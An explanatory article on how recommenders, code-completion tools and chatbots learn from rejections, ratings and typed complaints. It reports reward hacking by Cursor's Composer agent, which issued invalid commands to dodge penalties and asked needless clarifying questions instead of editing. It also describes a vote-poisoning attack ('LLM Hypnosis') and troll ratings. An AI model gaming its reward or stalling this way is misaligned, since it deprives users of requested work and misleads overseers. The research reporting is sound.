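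Like inverse propensity weighting, the limit does nothing for people who never press a button. The people who reject most have the greatest influence on the shared threshold, so everyone else gets more filtering than necessary. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user who has given enough feedback. Their method also assumes that people's dislikes stay the same. If a man watched a betting video to the end and later decided to quit betting, the video would still count as a safe replacement.

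### Why a dislike is not a low score

The method can also be wasteful, because a low score doesn't always mean dislike. A shopper may be as unlikely to buy a lawnmower as wired headphones, but dislike only the headphones. To avoid confusing indifference with dislike, Chen and colleagues trained CoNRec, their model for Taobao, to predict dislikes directly instead of reversing a model of likes. In one training task, the model receives one item that a shopper rejected and three that the same shopper bought, and has to identify the rejected one.

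Adding this task raised the model's accuracy from 28 to 51 per cent at finding the one disliked item among 20. The complete model reached 70 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier method and 5 per cent for guessing. But on Kuaishou, two recommenders that learned from rejections needed more replacements to meet the same limit than two that did not, probably because there were too few rejections.

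Filtering makes rejections even harder to learn from. Platforms usually remove rejected items permanently, so a shopper's next rejection depends largely on which items remain. Chen and colleagues found that the next rejected item belonged to the shopper's most disliked category only 7 per cent of the time, and to one of the four most disliked categories 17 per cent of the time. All rejections over the following seven days covered 48 per cent of those four categories. They therefore trained CoNRec to predict a week of rejections, and penalised it for proposing items similar to ones the shopper later responded to well.

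This reduces the distortion but can't recover reactions to items that the shopper never sees. If a woman rejects baby clothes and becomes pregnant two years later, a permanent filter will still hide them, and the platform will have no sign that her dislike has ended unless she searches for them. Filtering with CoNRec could make this worse because it would also hide items that the shopper has never rejected.

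A platform can let each filter expire, as Twitter did over 140 days, or occasionally show a filtered item to see how the user responds. Either method would work for a filter on baby clothes, but showing gambling content to someone who has given up gambling could cause a relapse. That person would be safer with a list of blocked topics that only they can change.

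## Code completion: learning from dismissed suggestions

Code completion tools can learn from much more feedback than shopping and video apps, whose users rarely bother to reject anything. As a programmer types, the tool predicts what comes next and shows it in grey text. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion, or dismisses it by pressing Escape or continuing to type. Nearly every suggestion therefore gets a response within seconds from the person who knows what the code is for.

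Only some of these dismissals are explicit. Pressing Escape is deliberate, but when someone keeps typing, the tool has to infer a rejection. de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, count the two separately for JetBrains, a maker of code editors, because they think active cancellations are more likely to show frustration. Other systems treat them alike. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of a method used by the code editor Cursor records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

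### Cursor's 25 per cent threshold

Cursor's completion feature, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025 Cursor released a version trained on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

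$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is more than 25 per cent. Below that, the model does better by staying silent.

More generally, if an acceptance adds $a$ to the reward and a rejection subtracts $b$, the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above $b/(a+b)$. With no penalty for rejections, this threshold would be zero, and the model would gain by suggesting something at every keystroke. In Cursor's example, one useful suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones. That ratio is a judgement about how much interruption programmers should put up with, and it can't be learned from the clicks. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

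GitHub Copilot, an older completion tool, used a separate filter in 2022. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained the model that writes the suggestions, using a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

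Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or silence), $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes that action. The left-hand side is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise its average reward $J$. In practice, each acceptance makes similar suggestions more likely and each rejection makes them less likely.

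Like a thumbs-down, a rejection doesn't show what the right answer would have been. But Tab can become more likely to show nothing instead of making another guess, and a missing suggestion is only a small inconvenience to the programmer.

The formula works only with reactions to the current model, because an updated model makes different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases each update to users and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrive evenly through the day, each round covers roughly 25 to 33 million.

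### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but users were interrupted less often. If users had accepted 30 per cent of the old model's suggestions, which is about the rate at JetBrains, the number of rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30 per cent.

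GitHub got similar results by a different route. For Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code, it used a large reasoning model to grade the suggestions during training. Acceptances and dismissals helped GitHub choose between versions in A/B tests. Each row below compares a release with the version it replaced:

| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted (calculated) |
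|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Cursor's figures therefore don't show that training directly on dismissals works better than training with a grader. The table can't show which method is better either, because the two companies started from different models and had different users.

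### Withholding what programmers would reject

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues had already studied how to predict rejections, using records of 535 programmers working with Copilot. In their two-stage method, one model uses the code so far to determine whether to request a suggestion. If one is requested, a second model uses both the code and the suggestion to determine whether to show it. According to de Moor and colleagues, the method could avoid generating 13 per cent of suggestions and hide 25 per cent of those generated, and programmers would have rejected 95 per cent of the hidden ones.

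Programmers accepted 27.5 per cent of Copilot's suggestions in 2022, so hiding suggestions at random would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. If a filter hid 25 of every 100 suggestions and was right about 95 per cent of those, it would hide only one or two that programmers would have accepted, and the acceptance rate would rise to 35 per cent.

This test used past records, so it couldn't show how people would behave if they saw fewer suggestions. JetBrains tested a filter on live users, and it raised the acceptance rate by 33 to 48 per cent, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 per cent, but with only 62 to 151 users in each group, those falls were not statistically significant. A larger test, with about 3,500 users, added a model that decides whether to request a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7 per cent,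 and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4 per cent, which was statistically significant.

A tool can thus raise its acceptance rate by helping less. In the extreme case, it could suggest only closing brackets and have almost all of them accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that focusing on the acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. Mozannar and colleagues likewise found that using acceptance as the reward for deciding what to show can lower the quality of suggestions.

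As with the filters on Taobao, users can't respond to suggestions that a filter hides, so JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased data for new ones. This makes the product noticeably worse for the affected users, so the company has much less data for training its filter than it would like. Cursor's method reduces the problem because it relies on some randomness in the model's behavior, so the model should occasionally show a suggestion it would usually withhold.

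### Wrong, badly timed or not read

In the 2022 paper *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to complete a task with Copilot, then watch a recording and label what they had been doing at each moment. The programmers accepted 80 per cent of the suggestions that appeared while they were checking Copilot's work, but only 7 per cent while they were writing new code. They probably hadn't read many of the suggestions they dismissed. Like Facebook's archivers, a programmer who dismisses 93 per cent of suggestions while writing gives little evidence about any one of them.

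Timing matters for larger suggestions too. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) gave 15 developers an assistant that made 229 unprompted offers of advice on code quality over five days. Developers took up 52 per cent of the offers that came just after they had committed finished changes to a project. They took up 31 per cent of those that came just after they had declined an AI edit and dismissed 62 per cent, and one developer compared these offers to advertising. The advice differed between the two situations, so timing may not explain the whole gap. But in earlier sessions with seven developers, the researchers had found that people often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved.

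Some developers also accept far more suggestions than others. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at one company. Suggestions were more likely to be accepted when the developer and project had a record of accepting them. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no meaningful difference. A model trained on everyone's dismissals could therefore learn more about who is using it than about which code is good.

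A single threshold for showing suggestions doesn't suit everybody. Some Copilot users complained that next edit suggestions appeared too readily, while others wanted to see more of them and see them sooner. GitHub is exploring a version that adapts to whether each person accepts, dismisses or ignores its suggestions.

### Accepted code that is wrong

Acceptances can mislead as well. Mozannar's participants sometimes accepted code before checking it, because they wanted to see it with colour highlighting or because it made sense only with the lines that followed. They later edited 53 per cent of these suggestions, compared with 18 per cent of those they had checked first. Cursor's simplified reward would be 0.75 for both kinds.

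Many programmers may never properly check the code they accept. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 269 professional developers, students and hobbyists about AI-suggested edits. Only 28.6 per cent said they always reviewed the code thoroughly, and 12.3 per cent said they explicitly checked its security. More than half said they accepted suggestions because the code looked clean. The respondents came from one company and one university, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But if this behaviour is common, training on acceptances will reward tidy code just as much when it has a security hole.

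A company can instead measure how much accepted code remains after a set time, for example ten minutes, as Mozannar and colleagues suggest. This would catch code that programmers accept just to inspect and then delete, but it would miss a security hole that nobody notices, since that code could remain for years.

### An agent that avoided risky edits

In March 2026 Cursor reported using a similar method to train Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to written requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and can release a new version about every five hours. In A/B tests, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

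The training also produced reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the job better. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

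Tab's threshold shows how this can happen. Suppose, for simplicity, that edits earn the same rewards as Tab's suggestions and a question earns zero. Composer would then earn more on average by asking a question whenever an edit has less than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, even if it has already asked five. A programmer can keep typing when Tab suggests nothing, but someone who asked an agent to repair a program still needs the repair after another question.

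Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users than in simulations, because people with work to do are less forgiving. This is probably true of failures that users notice and that lower the reward. But the rewards Cursor derived from users caused Composer to edit code less often, and Cursor discovered this by monitoring how often it made edits. Training without live users has similar problems. An early version of GitHub's completion model padded its suggestions with comments because its training had favoured longer completions.

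### Why these dismissals teach more than most

Chat users rate few of the replies they get, but almost everybody who sees a code completion either accepts or dismisses it. Cursor therefore doesn't have to guess what a large group of silent users thinks. Accidental dismissals largely average out over so many responses, but the effect of a shared habit, such as accepting whatever looks tidy, doesn't.

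Programmers also respond quickly enough that it is clear what they are reacting to. In Mozannar's study, people took about six seconds on average to accept or dismiss a suggestion, with the relevant code still on the screen. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours at a time, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because people would be judging a finished result. But a single verdict on several hours of work won't show which of the agent's many decisions was bad.

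Pressing Tab also indicates only that the programmer wants this code here and now. Programmers are well placed to judge that, but they can't always tell whether the code is secure. If they dismiss the suggestion and write something else, their own code gives the tool an example of what they wanted, which a thumbs-down alone doesn't.

A completion tool can show nothing when its confidence in a suggestion is low. A chat assistant rarely has that option, because the user has asked it something and can give a thumbs-down to a refusal as easily as to a wrong answer.

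## BlenderBot 3: asking users why, and coping with ratings given in bad faith

To improve a chat assistant, its developers need to know what was wrong with its bad answers. In August 2022 Meta put a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website, partly to find out. The bot is now far behind current assistants, but Meta published much more about its feedback than companies usually do. Adults in the United States could talk to it about anything, and Meta released the conversations of those who agreed. (The chatbots in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, some of which became more controversial, learned from this data.)

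### A thumbs-down and a reason

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface in which users who pressed thumbs-down on a message then chose a reason from a menu: off topic or ignoring me, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or adverts, or other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users rated about 4.5 per cent of the bot's messages, roughly seven times the rate for Cider Chat, perhaps because a banner on the site told them that feedback could improve the bot. Nearly half of the ratings were thumbs-downs. The researchers also had paid raters judge samples of the messages, three raters to each, and took the majority view:

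| User's reaction | Share of bot messages | Share of these that raters called bad |
|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 0.85% | 62% |
| Nonsensical | 1.04% | 47% |
| Inappropriate | 0.10% | 54% |
| Other reason | 0.21% | 30% |
| Thumbs-up | 2.26% | 10% |
| No rating | about 95.5% | 18% |

Overall, the raters judged about half of the messages with a thumbs-down to be bad, nearly three times the rate for unrated messages. The reason users gave adds information, since raters agreed with "off topic" twice as often as with "other". An earlier trial reported 79 per cent agreement with thumbs-downs, but it counted a message as bad if any of the three raters disliked it.

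Some of the disputed thumbs-downs may have been right, since a user can spot a false answer about their own town that a paid rater would miss. The menu choices don't reveal these cases, because users have to pick the same option for a plausible falsehood as for gibberish.

Users also pressed thumbs-down on only about 6 per cent of the messages that raters would have called bad, if the samples are representative.

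Days after the launch, Meyer (2022) reported in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* that Meta was defending the bot, which was occasionally anti-Semitic. The gap between raters and users was particularly wide for offensive messages. Raters judged 1.1 per cent of the bot's messages inappropriate, but users flagged only 0.1 per cent. In conversations where Meta's safety filter had flagged more than one message in 20, raters found inappropriate replies four times as often as in ordinary conversations, yet users flagged them at almost the same rate. Meta AI (2022) required visitors to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Those who did so anyway presumably got the replies they wanted and so had no reason to flag them.

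### Which kinds of feedback helped

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared a bare thumbs-down with more detailed feedback. They paid people to chat with two older bots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, about everyday tasks such as finding healthy recipes. Both bots searched the web, picked out useful results and then wrote a reply, so a fault at any step could cause a bad reply.

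The workers rated every reply. When one was bad, they wrote a comment, chose the step that had gone wrong and corrected it, by supplying a better search query, the right passage from the results or a better reply. The researchers trained versions of each bot on different kinds of feedback, and paid workers judged the new versions in conversation:

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
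|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Thumbs only, to choose among finished replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Thumbs only, to steer each word | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the faulty step | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the faulty step, plus thumbs | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Correcting the faulty step helped more than any other single kind of feedback. If the bot searched for the wrong thing, a better query shows it how to search next time, whereas a better final reply doesn't show that the search was at fault. Adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these corrections improved both bots further.

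Training SeeKeR on thumbs ratings alone worked better than training it on corrected replies, possibly because SeeKeR, the stronger bot, could already produce a good reply to many questions and mainly needed help choosing it. BlenderBot 2 more often needed to be shown a good reply.

These results probably overstate how well every kind of feedback works outside the study. The workers had to rate every reply, which removes the selection effect, and few members of the public would correct a search query without being paid. The researchers warn that asking for so much detail could put people off using a bot.

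### Turning a complaint into a better reply

Written comments did poorly in the table partly because the researchers simply trained the bot to predict them. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) got more from the same data by converting the comments into corrections.

The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise bad replies, then a second model to rewrite them. Given the conversation, the bad reply and the user's comment, the second model wrote 60 alternatives, and the classifier picked the most promising. The researchers then trained the bot on these rewritten replies and on replies that were already good. They left out comments that gave the model too little information to improve the reply. "You are talking nonsense!" indicates only that a reply was bad, while a complaint about a sudden change of subject also indicates how to fix it.

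This raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies from 33.2 to 41.9 per cent, even though the researchers used thumbs and human corrections for only a fifth of the replies. But they assumed that a comment follows every bad reply. With the user's next message to read, the classifier was about 95 per cent accurate on the paid conversations. On real BlenderBot 3 conversations it managed 60 per cent, where guessing would score 50. (A later section covers complaints that people type in ordinary chats.)

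### Steering away from bad replies

Adding a method called DIRECTOR raised the share of good replies further, to 45.5 per cent. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a language model a second output. The usual output estimates how likely each word is to come next, and the new one estimates whether choosing that word would keep the reply acceptable. The model combines them:

$$P(x_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(\text{good}\mid x_t)^{\gamma}$$

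Here $x_t$ is a candidate for the next word, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\gamma$ sets how much the second output counts. Suppose a bot is commenting on a user's cooking, and the usual output gives "awful" a probability of 60 per cent and "tasty" 40 per cent. If the second output gives them a 10 and 90 per cent chance of being acceptable, then with $\gamma=1$ the probabilities become 14 and 86 per cent.

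DIRECTOR partly solves a problem with the plain thumbs-down, which lowers the probability of one reply without controlling what becomes more likely instead. DIRECTOR shifts that probability to words that are both plausible and acceptable. In a test with toxic prompts, people judged 107 of its 150 replies safe, compared with 54 for the ordinary model.

For BlenderBot 3x, the successor that Meta described in 2023, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 94,000 thumbs ratings from the public. It matched paid raters' unanimous verdicts 80.7 per cent of the time. A model trained on only about 23,000 paid labels matched them 88.8 per cent of the time, although a test based on paid raters' opinions favours a model trained on those opinions.

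Training a small version of the bot directly on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not improve it significantly. Having a reward model label all the bot's past messages, then training on those labels, worked better. The full-size BlenderBot 3x, trained this way with both public and paid labels, gave good replies 94.4 per cent of the time, up from 85.3 per cent. Public users pressed thumbs-down on 1.40 per cent of its messages, compared with 1.63 per cent before. Not all of the improvement came from the public's ratings, because the paid labels also contributed a lot.

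This training did not make the small version safer when people provoked it. When the researchers trained it only to avoid unsafe replies, it often became incoherent, probably because it had too few examples of what to say instead. They fixed this by also training it to change the subject politely in unsafe conversations, and not to do so in safe ones.

### Scoring the people who rate

A public chatbot also attracts people who rate its bad replies as good and its good replies as bad. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) call these people "trolls" and honest raters "helpers". They looked for trolls by checking how well each person's labels agreed with everyone else's.

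They did this indirectly. They divided the labels into several parts and trained a model on all but one part, then used it to predict the labels in the part they had left out. A label's agreement score $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the label the user chose. One of their methods combines this with $\bar f$, the average agreement score of the same user's other labels:

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\bar f$$

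The constant $\alpha$ sets how much a label's score depends on the label itself and how much on the user's other labels. The method discards labels that score below a threshold. Suppose two users each give a label that the model considers 40 per cent likely, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If one user's other labels average 0.9 and the other's average 0.2, the scores are 0.65 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the method keeps only the first label.

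To test such methods, the researchers simulated trolls by changing some of the labels on messages that paid workers had correctly marked safe or unsafe. A classifier trained on honest labels had an error rate of 4 per cent. When half of the users were trolls who reversed 80 per cent of their labels, the rate rose to 31 per cent.

Judging each label on its own cut the error rate to 19 per cent, and the formula above cut it to 15. The best method cut it to 12 per cent. It dropped every user whose labels conflicted with the model too often, then dropped any remaining conflicting labels. Removing the trolls' false labels perfectly would have cut the rate to 8 per cent. When there were no trolls, the best method raised the error rate from 4 to 5 per cent.

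The filter also failed against one kind of troll, who sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe, and it raised the error rate from 21 to 28 per cent. No honest user had labelled messages of that kind, so the model had little basis for identifying the false labels.

On real ratings, filtering out suspect users improved the accuracy of BlenderBot 3's reward model only slightly, from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. The filter may have missed many trolls, but there may also have been fewer false ratings than the visitors' behaviour suggested. Paid raters agreed with 64 per cent of users' "off topic" flags in the hostile conversations, slightly more than in ordinary ones, so people who insult a chatbot can still rate it honestly.

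### When the outlier is right

A consistency score measures disagreement, which also occurs among honest people. In Ju and colleagues' main test, only 54 per cent of the data the best method discarded came from trolling, and the rest was sound. Losing it did little damage because other helpers had labelled similar messages, but the loss would matter much more if the discarded labels came from the only people who knew the answer.

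Suppose an assistant gives an outdated drug dose. Most people who ask can't tell and press thumbs-up, so a model trained on the ratings puts the chance of a thumbs-down at 5 per cent. Three users press it anyway. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, their labels score as follows:

| Invented user | Average agreement on other labels | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who uses the assistant for everything | 0.90 | 0.475 | Kept |
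| Nurse who asks only about drug doses | 0.05 | 0.05 | Discarded |
| Troll who reverses every rating | 0.10 | 0.075 | Discarded |

Scoring the person protects the first nurse, whose label would fail if judged alone. But the second nurse, whose ratings may be the most useful, scores lower than the troll. The same could happen to speakers of a dialect the assistant misunderstands, if most of what they rate involves that dialect. Changing the threshold can't separate the second nurse from the troll, because the ratings don't show which of them is right.

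The developer needs other evidence. A follow-up question would help, since the nurse can give the current dose and somebody can look it up. Ju and colleagues mention letting trusted users settle such cases, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism. Doing either for every rating would take a lot of work, but a developer could at least check a sample of the thumbs-downs that a filter discards, starting with medicine and other subjects where mistakes are dangerous.

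### One user's votes

Trolls of this kind make a model generally worse, but a more careful attacker might want it to repeat one particular falsehood. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user with no special access can cause this using only prompts and votes. Once a developer trains on the votes, the change affects the model's answers to all users.

In the experiments, models became more likely to produce invented facts, false financial news and insecure code. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the problem. The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious votes, and adding honest votes on other subjects did little to cancel them, although companies have tended to assume that a few malicious votes will disappear among many honest ones.

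Hillel and colleagues used small open models and could not test whatever safeguards commercial systems have. The effect was strongest when the model had to choose between two given answers. In open-ended answers, false facts seldom appeared unless there were very many malicious votes, though insecure code appeared often. The result therefore shows a weakness in training on votes, but it does not show that one person could easily change what a major assistant says. By comparison, burying a post on X through false reports would probably take an organised group.

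Hillel and colleagues call on developers to audit and filter user feedback before training on it. Developers could also limit how much any one account contributes, and compare a model's factual answers before and after each update. Consistency scores will probably help less with obscure subjects, because few other people will have rated similar replies. An unusual cluster of votes on an obscure claim might come from an attacker or from a rare user with expert knowledge, such as a nurse who knows the correct dose, so the developer should check the claim before training on the votes or discarding them.

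## Complaints typed into the chat: noise, or information a model lacks?

BlenderBot 3 asked users to explain a thumbs-down, but people also complain to chatbots unprompted, by typing "no, that's wrong" or rephrasing their request. Researchers disagree about whether such messages can improve a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found them a noisy and unreliable source of training data. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) replied that training on the complaints does improve models, but that automated graders don't detect the improvement.

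### What people type

The same three authors had earlier counted these messages. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. In 77 of them, users had reacted to the quality of a reply, 101 times in all:

| What the user did | Example | Cases |
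|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointed out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Only 13 of the 92 negative messages gave no more detail than a thumbs-down. Negative messages outnumbered praise by about ten to one, whereas about three-quarters of the thumbs ratings on Claude were positive. This is probably because users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it.

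Chat logs therefore contain far more complaints than feedback buttons collect. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. It classed 26.5 per cent of them as repeat attempts at a request, with some feedback included. That category is broad enough to include requests for more details, which may come from users who were happy with the first answer. A typed correction is explicit feedback, but a rephrased request is closer to implicit feedback because the user may only want an answer.

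Language models are also poor at picking out complaints. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini an improved prompt and tested it on 109 conversations in which they had labelled every user message after the first. It found 36 per cent of the feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged were feedback. When it also had to separate complaints from praise, only 30 per cent of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints. This matters because Liu and colleagues used the same detector to choose the data for their experiments.

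### A fresh attempt did about as well

Liu and colleagues first checked whether people were complaining about refusals. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies in both LMSYS and WildChat, and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. The researchers concluded that people mostly complain because an answer was unsatisfying, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not judge the answers themselves. Some complaints are certainly unfair. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model trained on WildChat, gives the example of a user who objects when a model rightly refuses a sensitive question. Praise can also mislead, since some users in the logs praised a model for harmful answers, apparently to encourage more.

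The researchers then took 1,000 complaints from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in the logs, answer each original request twice. For the "rewrite", it saw the old answer and the complaint. For the "fresh attempt", it saw only the request. A reward model scored the answers, sometimes with the complaint in view and sometimes without:

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
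|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite beats old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Fresh attempt beats old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite beats fresh attempt | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

When the reward model was given the user's complaint, both kinds of new answer usually beat the old one, but a stronger model's answers would probably have done so anyway. The last row isolates the value of the complaint by comparing the two kinds of new answer. The rewrite won slightly less than half the time, even when the reward model was given the complaint.

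Liu and colleagues also trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of each kind. They tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on WildBench, whose questions come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 graded both. With training data from WildChat, the scores were:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
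|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh attempts at random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh attempts at requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites based on complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on rewrites gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Results with LMSYS data were similar, except that rewrites did not help Mistral on MT-Bench. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. Practice at inferring unstated wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

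They also tried training on good and bad labels alone, without the content of the messages, using KTO, a method for unpaired labels. Mistral improved, though far less than with new answers. Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench.

### Repairing answers with a planted error

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected a problem with the grading, so in 2026 they built a test in which they knew what was wrong with every answer. They took 500 hard questions, mainly about software, maths and logic, along with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then inserted one error in each answer, in four different ways. It swapped a cause with its effect, left out an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one of their examples, removing the last few words from a command to delete inactive accounts from a database makes it delete every account.

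Gemini also wrote three complaints about each error, in the style of a hurried user. One explained how to fix the error, one only named the problem, and one just stated that the answer was wrong. Two models then revised the answers, Gemini 3 Flash itself and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. For comparison, both also revised them with an instruction to improve the answer but no complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error:

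| Complaint | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The bare complaint helped both models about a third as much as the full one. BlenderBot's developers had also found that detailed corrections helped more than thumbs ratings alone. The weaker of the two models gained more from every kind of complaint, presumably because it could find fewer of the errors by itself.

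The bare "wrong" is the complaint closest to a thumbs-down, but these figures probably overstate how useful a thumbs-down is. Every complaint in the test was about a real error, whereas paid raters agreed with only about half of the thumbs-downs on BlenderBot 3. A model that acts on a mistaken "wrong" may damage a correct answer, and the researchers did not test for this. The larger model's gain of 3.4 points could also be chance, because the researchers tried the two weaker complaints on only 400 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The bare "wrong" raised Gemini's repair rate for three types of error but lowered it by 5.2 points for swapped causes and effects.

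The test also measures revision, which is easier than learning from a complaint. To revise an answer, a model only has to find the fault in that answer, whereas a developer who trains on the complaint wants the model to avoid similar faults when it answers other people.

### Repairs that the judge missed

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Including the complaint raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 70 to 89 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 26 to 53 per cent.

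They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro as an LLM judge, a language model that compares other models' replies. It saw both revisions but not the complaint, and chose the better one. The most telling cases are those in which only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the fault, so that a good judge should always choose it:

| Revisions compared | Judge chose the repaired answer | Judge chose the faulty answer |
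|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 39.0% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 17.3% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 40.5% |

The judge could spot the planted errors when the answers differed in little else, choosing the original over the corrupted version at least 96 per cent of the time. It did much worse when the two answers differed in many other ways. When models had no complaint to work from, a larger share of their revisions changed tone and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge rewarded this polish.

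They also found that a model judges revisions less accurately on questions where it needed a complaint to fix its own answer. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 72.2 per cent of the time on those questions, compared with 87.7 per cent on questions where it had fixed its own answer unaided. This is the best evidence that complaints can contain information a model lacks. It also means that a developer who uses a similar model to choose which complaints to learn from will tend to throw away the most informative ones.

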